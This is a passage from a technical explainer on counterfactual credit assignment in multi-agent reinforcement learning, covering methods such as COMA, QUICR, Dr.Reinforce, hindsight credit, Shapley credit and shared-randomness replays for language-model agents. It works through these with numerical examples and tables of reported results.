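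In this setting, each agent acts only once per episode, so the method handles the long-term effects of one action but not a sequence of choices. With a linear rule, the designer could subtract several actions in the same way, as long as the other agents' later actions did not depend on them.

Wolpert and Lawson tested the method on 50 simulated agents. With linear dynamics, the clamped utility clearly outperformed G, even when the baseline could use only a quarter of the final state. They also tried hiding the same parts of the state from both terms of the utility. The utility was then no longer fully factored, and its measured agreement with G fell to about 90%. Hiding those parts from both terms still consistently gave better results than hiding them from the baseline alone, because the hidden parts no longer added noise to the difference.

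A small loss of alignment can therefore be worth accepting for a much clearer signal, which may also be why the step-by-step average action worked so well on the token grid. But accepting this loss does not always help. In a harder test with nonlinear dynamics, where most changes made G worse, one of the two utilities with hidden parts in both terms was among the best and the other came last.

### Thousands of agents

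Removing agents one at a time can be slow in a very large team. *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards* (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau) considers problems such as managing a taxi fleet, where the result depends on how many taxis are in each area and what they do, not on which taxis they are. A table of counts can then replace a list of all the agents. An earlier paper, *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (2018), showed that a learner can estimate policy gradients by sampling such tables, which remains practical for large populations.

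Removing one taxi lowers one of the counts by 1. If G is a smooth function of the counts, its derivative with respect to that count approximates the resulting loss in G, and this value is the same for all taxis doing the same thing in the same area. The expected-action utility is approximately the derivative for the action taken minus the probability-weighted average of the derivatives for the available actions.

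If n taxis in an area earn the team √n points, the approximation is very good for a large fleet and poor for a small one.

| Taxis in the area | Exact loss from removing one | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.02502 | 0.02500 |
| 4 | 0.268 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that such approximate utilities had high variance and worked poorly in small populations. They developed an alternative that uses a learned value function and tested it on populations of 5 to 8,000 agents.

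A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, objected that the counts are whole numbers, so a derivative with respect to them is not well defined. The reviewer also criticised the paper for giving no minimum population size. The first objection is less serious if the formula, such as √n, is also defined between whole numbers. The average-action baseline similarly needs a G that accepts fractions of an action. But if a district is safe only when at least three police officers patrol it, removing the third officer loses all the value of the patrol, while the derivative is zero on either side of the threshold and undefined at it.

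## Using a learned estimate of what follows

The last-step approximation compares an agent's move with the other moves available at the same step, but it undervalues moves whose benefits come later. A learned function can correct this by estimating the reward still to come after each move. This still takes only one evaluation per available move at each step, and the designer doesn't have to rerun the system without the agent. But the function has to be accurate, and learning it takes many episodes.

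### How Q-learning relates to counterfactual utilities

Standard reinforcement learning contains counterfactual utilities of this kind. In the construction by Agogino and Tumer described earlier, removing a state's decision-maker ends the episode, so that decision-maker's difference utility is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Monte Carlo estimation, one of the simplest learning methods, stores this same sum as the value of a move.

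The sum is known only when the episode ends. To learn sooner, a decision-maker can replace the later rewards with their expected value, which it can look up in the stored values of the next state. If the agent rarely explores, it will probably make the move with the highest stored value there, so

estimated utility = immediate reward + highest stored value at the next state

This is the target that Q-learning uses.

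In the earlier fork example, one branch leads to a rock worth 4 and the other along an empty track to a junction with two rocks worth 10 each. Before the rover has explored the junction, its stored values for the exits are zero, so the track has an estimated utility of 0 and the rock worth 4 looks better. Once the rover has tried one of the exits, the track's estimate rises to 10.

Monte Carlo estimation would give the track 10 points after the first trip, but it also lowers the scores of early moves when later moves are mistakes. If one exit were empty and the rover took it, the track would score 0. Q-learning avoids this by scoring the track as if the rover will choose the best exit, but its estimate is only as accurate as the stored values.

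For a team, Agogino and Tumer proposed one decision-maker for each pair of an agent and a square, or 102,400 for 100 agents on a 32 × 32 grid. Removing one decision-maker stops only one agent while its teammates continue, so the later rewards no longer fall to zero. How far they fall depends on the system, and the 2004 paper left this to further research.

### Combining a counterfactual reward with a learned future

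Agogino and Tumer (2006), in *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, proposed a method for teams. QUICR stands for "Q Updates with Immediate Counterfactual Rewards". The agent learns from

(team reward now − team reward now without the agent) + highest stored value at the next state

The subtraction removes much of the teammates' noise from the current reward, and the stored value accounts for later steps.

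Suppose a lane with x cars earns the team x × (10 − x) points, and a driver chooses between two routes of two lanes each. The other cars stay in their lanes.

| Route | Cars in first lane, including the driver | Driver's contribution | Cars in second lane, including the driver | Driver's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 − 24 = 1 | 5 | 25 − 24 = 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 − 25 = −1 | 2 | 16 − 9 = 7 | 6 |

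Route 1 is better if the driver counts only the first lane. Once the driver has learned that the second lane of route 2 is worth 7, route 2 scores −1 + 7 = 6 and becomes the better choice. This matches the totals in the table, where the team earns 88 points if the driver takes route 2 and 84 if it takes route 1, a difference of 4.

The totals are right because each step's reward depends only on where the cars are at that step. If the driver slowed the cars behind it and made them late for the next lane, removing the driver for one step at a time would miss the delay. The token grid has the same problem because a token taken now is missing later.

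In Agogino and Tumer's traffic simulation, QUICR-learning significantly outperformed a Q-learner with single-step counterfactual rewards. It also beat ordinary Q-learning and a version with local rewards. On a grid task, it improved performance by up to ten times over existing methods.

### How COMA works

QUICR learns a value for each agent's own moves, but the best-known method of this type learns the value of the whole team's joint action. Foerster and colleagues call it COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. It trains the agents in five steps:

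1. Each agent acts on its own observations, while the training program records the full state and everyone's actions.
2. A neural network called the critic learns to estimate Q(s, a, o), the team's average future reward if the agent takes action a in state s, its teammates take actions *o*, and everyone then follows their current policies.
3. For each agent, the program gives the critic the state and the teammates' actions. One pass through the network produces a value for every action the agent could have taken.
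4. The program averages these values, weighted by the agent's current action probabilities, and subtracts the average from the value of the action taken.
5. It adjusts the agent's policy in proportion to the difference, making actions with positive scores more likely.

The score in the fourth step is the agent's *advantage*:

A(s, a, o) = Q(s, a, o) − Σ π(a′) Q(s, a′, o)

It has the same form as the expected-action utility, with the critic's estimate in place of G. The baseline contributes nothing to the average policy gradient, so it does no harm that the baseline depends on the current policy.

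The critic's design keeps the computation small. For five agents with ten actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs. Foerster and colleagues' network needs only ten, because it takes the teammates' actions as input. The agents don't need the critic after training, so it can use information that they never observe.

### A small calculation

The corridor example from the last-step section shows what a learned estimate of the future adds. Agent 1 moves right twice and collects the 10-point token on square 3, unless agent 2 has already taken it. Agent 2 can move right twice to reach a 5-point token, or go left and take the 10-point token. Agent 2 chooses each move with probability ½, and the critic is perfect.

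At the first step, going left is worth 10, since nothing more can be collected. Going right is worth 12.5, the average of the 15 points for continuing and the 10 for turning back. The baseline is 11.25, so the advantages are −1.25 for left and +1.25 for right. After a first move to the right, the advantage is 15 − 12.5 = +2.5 for continuing and 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 for turning back. After a first move to the left, both second moves have an advantage of 0.

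| Agent 2's moves | Advantage at step 1 | Advantage at step 2 | Sum | Exact expected-action utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | +1.25 | +2.5 | +3.75 | +3.75 |
| Right, left | +1.25 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Left, right | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Left, left | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

The sums match the exact utility, which required averaging over all four sequences. Suppose r_t is the team's reward at step t and V_t is the average reward still to come, measured just before agent 2 moves at that step. The move's value is then r_t + V_{t+1}, and its advantage is r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t. When we add the advantages over all steps, every intermediate V cancels, leaving G − V_1. V_1 is the average of G over all of agent 2's sequences, which is the expected-action baseline.

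The match is exact only if the moves determine what happens and the teammates' moves are fixed. If the teammates act at random, the critic averages over their later moves, while the expected-action utility uses the moves they actually made.

### Results in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The game can't be reset to an arbitrary state and replayed with one action changed, so a learned estimate was the practical choice. Each agent saw only as far as its weapon could reach. The team earned points for damaging and killing enemies, lost half a point for each point of damage it took, and received a large bonus for winning.

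The table gives average win percentages after training. Each learning method had 35 independent runs per scenario.

| Team | Hand-written rule | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

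The methods in the last two columns both use a central critic that learns the value of joint actions. They differ only in what they subtract, so comparing them isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline. The baseline adds between 4 and 10 percentage points, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every scenario except the wraiths. Giving the agents a central critic made a larger difference in three of the four scenarios.

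COMA did worse in the mixed battle than the hand-written rule, under which units run into range and attack one enemy at a time. Foerster and colleagues describe their agents as competitive with controllers that saw the whole map, but that comparison uses the best COMA agents rather than the average ones. The best agents won 65% to 98% of their battles.

### Learning rewards instead of future values

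The critic has a difficult learning task. Its training targets include its own estimates of later values, so errors can spread from one estimate to another. The targets also move as the critic and the policies change. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* proposes to avoid these problems by applying the counterfactual difference to each step's reward. The method, called Dr.Reinforce, gives the agent

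D_t = R(s_t, a_t, o_t) − Σ π(a′) R(s_t, a′, o_t)

at each step and scores a move by the discounted sum of D_t from that step onward. If the designer doesn't know the reward function R, a second version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict it. The predictor also has to cover all joint actions, but its targets are rewards that the team has actually received, so they don't change as it learns. Calculating the baseline takes one evaluation for each of the agent's actions.

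The paper compares the methods on two tasks, running each method ten times per task on a 10 × 10 grid. In one, rovers spread out to cover landmarks, and the team's reward depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest rover. In the other, predators follow a randomly moving prey, and the team earns a reward whenever the prey is within one square of a predator.

With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. Both had trouble with larger teams, but Dr.ReinforceR still did better than COMA. The version with the true reward function learned well at every team size. In the pursuit task, COMA with five or eight predators did worse than independent agents that learned from the team reward alone. The experimenters tuned every method's learning rates on teams of three and reused them for larger teams, so some of COMA's decline may come from the tuning.

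### What Dr.Reinforce loses

Dr.Reinforce brings back the main weakness of the last-step approximation. At the fork, a rover that chooses its moves with equal probability becomes more likely to take the 4-point rock, even with the exact reward function.

Using the agent's current probabilities doesn't help, because D still averages zero at every later step, so a move's average score reflects only its immediate effect.

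This conflicts with *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, which presents a proof that the subtraction leaves the average policy gradient unchanged and bases its convergence theorem on that result. But the baseline includes the rewards available in later states, and those states depend partly on the agent's current move. The proof treats this part of the baseline as independent of that move. Subtracting only the current step's average from the full return would keep the gradient correct but leave the teammates' noise in the later rewards.

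The tasks themselves can still explain the good results. A rover that moves towards an uncovered landmark usually raises the team's reward immediately, so a short-sighted score usually favours the right move. The pursuit task gives no reward for approaching from a distance, but the agents observe relative positions, so a policy that learns to move towards nearby prey may do the same when the prey is further away. Neither task resembles the fork, where the better route starts with a smaller reward.

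### Errors on actions the team rarely takes

COMA's baseline requires values for actions the agent did not take, and the critic may have had few training examples of them. In the grid tasks, each agent has five actions, so every state has 125 joint actions with three agents and 390,625 with eight.

The critic's error cancels in the subtraction only if it is the same for all of an agent's actions. Suppose the rover at the fork takes the track only 10% of the time, and the critic values the track at 3 instead of 10.

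| | Value of rock | Value of track | Baseline | Advantage of rock | Advantage of track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 |
| Critic with the error | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

The mistaken critic makes the track less likely, so the rover collects even less data that could correct the mistake.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* measured the networks' errors by comparing their predictions with the true rewards and with values estimated from 100 simulated continuations. It tested both networks on situations that the trained agents encountered and on uniformly random ones. COMA's critic generally had larger errors than the reward network, especially on the rover task. The reward network became less reliable for random situations as the number of rovers grew.

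However, a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the pursuit task with many predators, COMA's critic had a very low error while its agents performed badly. The critic had probably learned the value of a poor policy accurately.

### Gains that need two agents to change

Even with a perfect critic, COMA can't evaluate a change by two agents at once. Suppose two rovers can either lift a boulder together for 20 points or each collect a separate rock for 3 points. If only one tries to lift, the team gets only the 3 points for the other's rock. Each rover currently tries to lift 10% of the time.

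When both rovers lift, each has an advantage of 20 − (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 3) = +15.3. When a rover lifts alone, its advantage is 3 − (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6) = −2.7. A rover that lifts has a partner only 10% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.1 × 15.3 − 0.9 × 2.7 = −0.9. Both rovers therefore learn to stop lifting. This happens whenever each starts with less than a 15% chance of lifting.

The critic already assigns a value of 20 to lifting together, but the advantage formula changes only one agent's action at a time. A method could examine pairs instead. With eight agents and five actions each, there are 28 pairs with 25 joint actions each, or 700 values per step, compared with 40 for COMA. Larger groups soon bring back the combinatorial explosion.

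### The baseline that minimises variance

COMA's baseline can also make updates noisier than necessary, as in the earlier example of an agent that nearly always chose one action. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) divides the variance of an agent's update into parts that come from the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. The baseline affects only the last part.

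This is consistent with the earlier finding that baselines remove noise from teammates, because they remove only some of it. If a teammate adds a point to G whatever the agent does, that point multiplies the agent's random policy movement, so a baseline can reduce the noise it adds. But if the teammate's action changes which of the agent's actions is best, the average update changes direction, and no baseline can remove that variation.

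For each state and set of teammates' actions, the baseline with the lowest variance is

b(o) = Σ π(a) w(a) Q(a, o) ÷ Σ π(a) w(a)

where w(a) is the squared length of ∇log π(a), which measures how far choosing action a moves the policy. COMA weights the values by probability alone. The optimal baseline gives additional weight to rare actions because they move the policy the most.

In the earlier example, actions A, B and C were worth 0, 6 and 10 points, and the agent chose them with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

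| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Variance of an update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.8 |
| Expected-action | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Optimal | 3.5 | 1.5 |

All three produce the same average update. The optimal one also needs the weights w(a), which the program can calculate from the policy without further values from the critic. It doesn't correct the critic's errors, since it uses the same estimates of Q.

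### Learned counterfactuals in language-model training

Researchers now use similar comparisons to train language models that work over several turns, for example by searching for information and then writing an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for such models, describes a method called C3 that replaces one turn with a default and uses a language model to estimate how the rest of the episode would have gone. This amounts to a clamped utility with a learned estimate of what follows.

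According to the survey, the result depends on both the default and the model used to predict the continuation. The estimates are only that model's predictions unless someone checks them by restoring the original situation and trying the alternative. If the model is given the final outcome, it can also rate a lucky decision as a good one.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) relies less on imagined outcomes. In its two-agent version, one model (the thinker) writes reasoning about a problem and another (the solver) answers it. The thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for an answer the solver produces alone. The second reward is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. This method doesn't need a learned critic, but the solver has to generate an extra answer.

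### Would the reward have come anyway?

A critic predicts forward from an action to its rewards. *Counterfactual Contribution Analysis*, or COCOA, the method by Meulemans and colleagues mentioned earlier, starts from a reward and looks back. It trains a hindsight model to estimate how likely the agent was to have taken each action, given the reward that came later. The credit for an action is

P(action | situation, later reward) ÷ P(action | situation) − 1

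multiplied by the reward. If the reward was equally likely after every action, knowing about it says nothing about which action the agent took. The ratio is then 1 and the credit is zero.

Suppose a rover goes North or South with equal probability. Much later, it finds a 10-point sample 90% of the time if it went North and 30% of the time if it went South. It finds the sample on 60% of all trips, and it went North on 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75% of those. Each time it finds the sample, North gets a credit of (0.75 ÷ 0.5 − 1) × 10 = +5 and South gets −5. Averaged over all trips, the credits are +3 and −3. These are the correct advantages, because North is worth 9 points, South is worth 3 and the average of the two is 6.

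Every sample updates both actions, including the one the rover didn't take. Actions get no credit for unrelated rewards along the way if the hindsight model is accurate. But the correct hindsight probabilities depend on the agent's policy. If the rover starts going North 90% of the time, the share of successful trips that went North rises from 75% to 96%, although North is no better than before. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models are therefore usually trained only on recent data. One remedy is to have the model learn a correction to the current policy's probabilities, so that it uses those probabilities unchanged when the later reward is uninformative about the action.

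Ramesh and colleagues also found a weakness in COCOA that remains even with a perfect hindsight model. To avoid learning a separate reward model, COCOA credits immediate rewards as REINFORCE does, so noise in these rewards directly affects the update. Their method, R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards too. In a one-step test with two equally likely actions and very noisy rewards, this reduced the measured variance from 5.99 to 0.11. They prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step tasks or in tasks where only the final step has a reward, but it can be higher in other tasks.

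Longer experiments by Ramesh and colleagues show when hindsight helps. In one, an agent had to catch a falling fruit with a paddle that froze after a set number of steps, and random rewards arrived until the fruit landed. When the paddle froze after four of the 39 steps and the random rewards were large, R-HCA learned well, while an ordinary actor-critic (a policy-gradient learner with a critic) almost completely failed. With smaller random rewards, the actor-critic did best at nearly every freezing time. It was also much better at Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft-landing task with frequent feedback. Rewards in that task depend on speed, tilt and leg contact together, which they suggest makes it hard for a hindsight model to identify the action that earned a reward.

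*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses the frequencies of observed events, instead of the hindsight model, to test whether a step mattered. This test is simpler but applies to fewer kinds of task.

### Sharing credit among a sequence of actions

COCOA estimates what usually follows an action. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) instead ask what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently. Their method replaces some of the agent's actions, simulates the episode again, and compares the two results. The simulation reuses the original random events where the two episodes match and draws new ones where they differ.

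The method divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. An action's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of replacing the actions one at a time.

Suppose a rover earns 10 points if it picks up a drill and then uses it, and it normally does each with probability ½. In this episode it did both. If we redraw only the first choice from its policy, the average result falls by 5 points, to 5. Redrawing only the second has the same effect. Redrawing both lowers the average by 7.5 points, to 2.5. Adding the separate losses would give 10, which counts part of the loss twice. In the Shapley calculation, replacing an action lowers the average by 5 points if it is replaced first and by 2.5 if it is replaced second. Averaging these gives 3.75 for each action, for a total of 7.5.

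An exact calculation for 100 actions must consider 2¹⁰⁰ sets of replacements, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Li and colleagues sample sets instead and use each simulated episode to update the estimates for all the actions. With M samples, an episode of T steps requires M × T additional steps. They prove that the redistributed credit gives the same average policy gradient as the original reward. As with COMA, the learner must keep the baseline fixed during an update.

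The comparison also depends on an assumption about luck. Suppose each of two drills finds a 10-point sample half the time, and the rover succeeds with the first. If the drills' luck is independent, the second would have earned 5 points on average, so the choice of drill gets some credit. If success depends only on whether the ground contains a sample, the second drill would have succeeded too, so the choice gets no credit. The success rates are the same in both cases, so ordinary data can't show which one holds. Li and colleagues assume independence, which is consistent with any task's probabilities. In this example, the extra credit after a success and the blame after a failure cancel on average, but they add noise.

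The main test in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* had 100 steps and let the agent choose between a branch where skill earned the reward and one where luck did. Several older methods did as well as the paper's method or better without added noise, but the paper's method was the most successful with moderate noise. The paper also compares the methods in theory, and lists COCOA as correctly giving no credit to actions that have no effect but sometimes failing to credit actions that do.

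A second test required up to 25 correct choices in a row, with a smaller reward available for giving up at any point. Every run started with one recorded success, so the methods had to learn from a success but did not have to find one. The older methods failed at 15 steps, while Li and colleagues' method continued to work if it also replayed the most important parts of past episodes. However, it simulated 16 alternatives for each real episode, which took 17 times as many steps per episode. It learned in fewer episodes but did not save simulation steps overall.

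## Estimating by sampling

A designer with a simulator can run some of the alternatives and average the results, instead of using a critic to predict how an episode would have continued. Tumer and colleagues dismissed this option in one sentence, writing that even Monte Carlo sampling (drawing cases at random) would yield "highly inaccurate estimates of the potential actions and their rewards". With ten steps and four possible moves at each step, there are over a million sequences, so 1,000 samples would cover less than 0.1% of them.

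This can be a problem if the goal is to find the reward of every sequence or the best sequence, because a program may have to try a large share of them. But the expected-action baseline requires only their average reward, and the accuracy of a sampled average doesn't depend on how many possible sequences there are. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

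### The error of an average

To estimate the baseline, the program draws a sequence from the agent's current policy, replays the episode with the teammates' recorded moves, and records the value of G. It repeats this n times and averages the results. Because the policy produces likely sequences more often, the program doesn't have to compute the probability of any sequence.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error. If the samples are independent and their values lie in a range of width R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

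R × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 4.3% of the range. The number of possible sequences doesn't appear in the formula. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

With the teammates' paths fixed, an agent that makes ten moves can add at most ten tokens to G, each worth at most 1 point, so G can vary by at most 10 points. A thousand samples therefore give the agent's baseline to within 0.43 points, however much the whole team collects. The typical error is smaller. For example, in the earlier corridor, where the agent reaches an 8-point token with probability 3/8, the exact baseline is 3, and 1,000 samples estimate it with a standard error of 0.12.

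### How many samples a baseline needs

A baseline doesn't have to be very accurate. Since the program draws the alternatives independently of what the agent did, errors in the estimate don't favour any of the agent's actions. They only add noise to its score. The added variance is the variance of G over the agent's alternatives, with its teammates held fixed, divided by n.

The table applies this to the earlier example of two rovers acting for one step, where rover 1 goes North half the time.

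| Baseline of rover 1 | Average variance of its score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8 |
| Rover 1 stays at home | 13.1 |
| Average of 1 sample | 24.9 |
| Average of 4 samples | 12.8 |
| Average of 10 samples | 10.3 |
| Average of 100 samples | 8.9 |
| Exact average | 8.7 |

A baseline estimated from one sample is worse than no baseline, because it adds noise from a second random choice. Four samples do slightly better than removing the rover, and ten remove most of the noise that the exact baseline would remove.

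On the token grid, sampling would also have been fast. If 100 agents each draw 1,000 sequences of 32 moves in each of 1,000 episodes, they simulate 3.2 billion moves in total. The exact absorbing-square calculation takes about 4,000 times as many operations. The same samples can also give a baseline for the reward at every step, since each simulated sequence produces a running total. The 2002 remark therefore overstates how hard the average is to obtain, at least for the task that prompted it.

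### Finding the best sequence

The remark is closer to the truth for an agent choosing which sequence to follow. A thousand random sequences will almost certainly include one from the best 1%. But the chance that they include the best of all 1,048,576 sequences is only about one in a thousand, and any other sequence may be worth much less.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng studied this problem in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). Their algorithm chooses an action as follows:

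1. From the current state, it simulates each of the k available actions C times, which gives k × C next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues to a depth of H steps.
3. Working backward, it values each action at its immediate reward plus the average value of the next states it sampled, and values each state at its best action.

The number of samples C depends on the required accuracy and the horizon, but not on the number of states, so the algorithm works even if there are infinitely many. However, the tree has (kC)ᴴ end points. With four actions and ten samples of each, that is 64,000 end points for three steps and about 10¹⁶ for ten. The theorem's guarantee requires more samples than this, which would make the tree even larger.

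Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that any algorithm that can only query a simulator needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls in the worst case to guarantee a nearly optimal choice. Their argument resembles the problem of opening a safe by making a series of binary choices when only one combination works. A failed attempt rules out only that combination, so the agent has to try about half of them on average.

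Twenty choices give over a million combinations, but estimating how well a *given* policy does, with the 4.3% error above, takes 1,000 runs of 20 steps, or 20,000 simulated steps. Averaging is easy because the policy already determines the weight of each branch.

### Where sampling the average fails

The lock also shows that an average can be hard to estimate. Suppose there are ten binary choices, the safe contains 1,024 points, and the agent chooses at random. The average is 1 point, but 38% of batches of 1,000 samples contain no success and so give an estimate of zero. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but its error bound of 4.3% of the range is 44 points here, which is too wide to be useful when the average is 1. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point takes about 100,000 samples.

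These errors cancel over many episodes, but a baseline should also follow the changes that teammates cause from one episode to the next. In episodes where a teammate empties the safe first, the correct baseline falls from 1 to 0, but a batch without a success gives the same estimate whether or not this happens.

Computing time is a problem even when rewards are not rare. On the token grid, one set of simulated sequences was enough for a whole episode. But if teammates react, and the designer wants a separate estimate at every step from the agent's actual position, 100 agents, 32 steps and 1,000 samples require 3.2 million rollouts per episode. At one millisecond per rollout, the rollouts for one episode take 53 minutes, and those for 1,000 training episodes take 37 days. Using 10 samples instead of 1,000 would reduce the 37 days to about nine hours.

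Many systems have no simulator. A rover on Mars, for example, can't return to yesterday's position and try the other valley. The designer of such a system has only recorded episodes, and the agents may have changed since producing them. Even with a simulator, stored samples go out of date as the agents learn, so the designer has to replace or correct them.

### Correcting old samples

To correct old data, importance sampling weights each recorded sequence by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weighted average is unbiased, provided the old policy could have produced every sequence that the new one might.

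The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it can become very large or very small. Suppose an agent went North with probability ½ at every step when it produced the data, and now does so with probability q. Over T steps, the average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is

[2q² + 2(1 − q)²]ᵀ

which grows exponentially with T unless q is still ½. Dividing the number of recorded sequences by this figure gives a rough idea of how many fresh samples they are worth.

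| New probability of North | 1,000 old sequences of 10 steps | 1,000 old sequences of 32 steps | 1,000 old sequences of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 905 | 727 | 370 |
| 0.7 | 227 | 9 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 7 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

A few large weights dominate the estimate in the last two rows. With q = 0.9, for example, a sequence of 32 moves North has a weight of about 150 million, but the old policy almost never produced it.

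Reweighting is manageable for a small change in one agent's behaviour, but not for the same change across a large team. If 100 agents each raise the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.55, and the designer has to reweight their joint history over 32 steps, each weight is a product of 3,200 ratios and the average squared weight is about 7 × 10¹³. Limiting the size of the weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards the old behaviour.

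### Using the same luck twice

Comparing the real run with the hypothetical run is more efficient when both use the same random events. Suppose a rover can take route A, worth 20 points in good weather and 10 in a storm, or route B, worth 18 and 8. A storm comes half the time. Route A is 2 points better in either kind of weather. If each simulation draws its own weather, the measured difference is −8, 2 or 12, with a variance of 50, and reducing the standard error to half a point takes 200 pairs of runs. If both runs in a pair have the same weather, one pair gives the exact difference.

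In general, if the two results have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ,

variance of the difference = 2v × (1 − ρ)

If the two runs are independent, ρ = 0 and their difference has a variance of 2v. A correlation of 0.9 lowers the variance to 0.2v, so a tenth as many pairs give the same accuracy. The expected difference doesn't change, because each run on its own is still an ordinary sample. But if the shared random draws help one run and hurt the other, the correlation is negative and the comparison is noisier than with independent runs.

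Sharing luck can also reduce variance that extra rollouts can't. Suppose a program compares the result of one real episode with the average of many simulated alternatives. More simulations make the average more accurate, but they don't remove the luck in the real episode. If such episodes succeed 55% of the time, the variance of the comparison can't fall below 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. A hypothetical run with the same luck as the real episode can cancel some of that variance.

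### TWICE

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that answers questions with a search tool. The model writes some reasoning and a query, reads the results, and may search again before answering. The tool always returns the same passages for the same query, and a program checks the answer against the correct one. All the luck in an episode therefore comes from the model's random choice of words.

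A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a score. TWICE adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This produces every token with exactly its softmax probability, while putting all the randomness into numbers that the program can reproduce later. It then estimates the credit for a turn in four steps:

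1. The model completes an episode using one set of random numbers.
2. The program returns to the chosen turn and has the model write an alternative with new random numbers.
3. The model continues from there, using the original random numbers for all later turns.
4. The credit is the reward of the original episode minus the reward of its "twin".

TWICE labels each random number by turn, line and position within the line, because the two versions of a turn may differ in length. If the program read the numbers in order, one extra word would shift all the later numbers. With the labels, the runs use the same numbers again from the next line or turn.

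To see why this helps with small effects, suppose one query leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and another 45%. If their results are independent, the worse query wins about 20% of comparisons, and it takes about 140 pairs to identify the better one with 95% confidence. Now suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides both results, so that the better query succeeds if the number is below 0.55 and the worse one if it is below 0.45. The results then differ only 10% of the time, always in favour of the better query, and 29 pairs are enough. If the gap is 1 percentage point instead of 10, it takes about 13,600 pairs with independent results and 299 with a shared random number.

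Surio and colleagues prove that the number of pairs needed for an effect of size Δ grows like 1/Δ² with independent randomness and like 1/Δ with shared randomness. The result assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the worse choice rarely beats the better one.

The actual correlation between twins was weaker than in this example, averaging 0.57, which reduced the variance to 43% of its value under independent sampling. The correlation fell from 0.72 for decisions that changed the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points to 0.21 for those that changed it by more than 40 points. This pattern is useful because large effects are easy to detect even with less variance reduction.

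TWICE also saves computation by creating twins at only some turns, more often when the results are predicted to differ and the rest of the episode is short. If it tests a turn with probability ¼, it multiplies the resulting credit by four to keep the average correct. When the alternative turn is identical to the original, the credit is zero and no simulation is needed.

The table compares methods for training a model with about 3 billion parameters. GRPO scores each episode relative to others on the same question and gives every turn in the episode that score. CRR compares a turn with one alternative whose random outcomes are independent, and VinePPO estimates values from fresh continuations before and after each turn. The last column shows how often the credit had the wrong sign among decisions with a noticeable effect. Surio and colleagues determined the true effects by running 128 rollouts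 for each of 1,036 decisions.

| Method | Average score on seven question sets (%) | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO | Credit with the wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 1.0 | 31.8 |
| CRR | 40.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8 | 3.2 | 18.6 |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Giving GRPO twice as many episodes raised its score only to 38.1, so extra computation doesn't explain TWICE's 5.3-point gain over GRPO. When Surio and colleagues made the luck independent and kept the rest of TWICE, the score was 41.2. Sharing luck therefore added only 1.5 of the 5.3 points, although it had a much larger effect on the proportion of wrong signs.

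The method needs tools that give the same response to repeated requests. When the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation fell to 0.36, but TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. Long continuations also weaken the correlation because small differences accumulate, and the researchers allowed at most eight searches. They trained one agent at a time. In a team, the program could also reuse the teammates' random numbers, but each message that a teammate wrote differently could make the runs diverge further.

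### Replaying a team's conversation

Teams of language models are harder to score than rovers in one respect, because each action is a whole message. Even with only two possible words at each of 200 positions, a model could write about 10⁶⁰ different messages. A program can't list them all to compute an average, but it can estimate the average by sampling a few messages from the model.

These teams are also easier to replay than most. The whole history may be a text file, so the program can go back to a saved prefix (everything written before a certain message), insert a different message and let the remaining agents continue.

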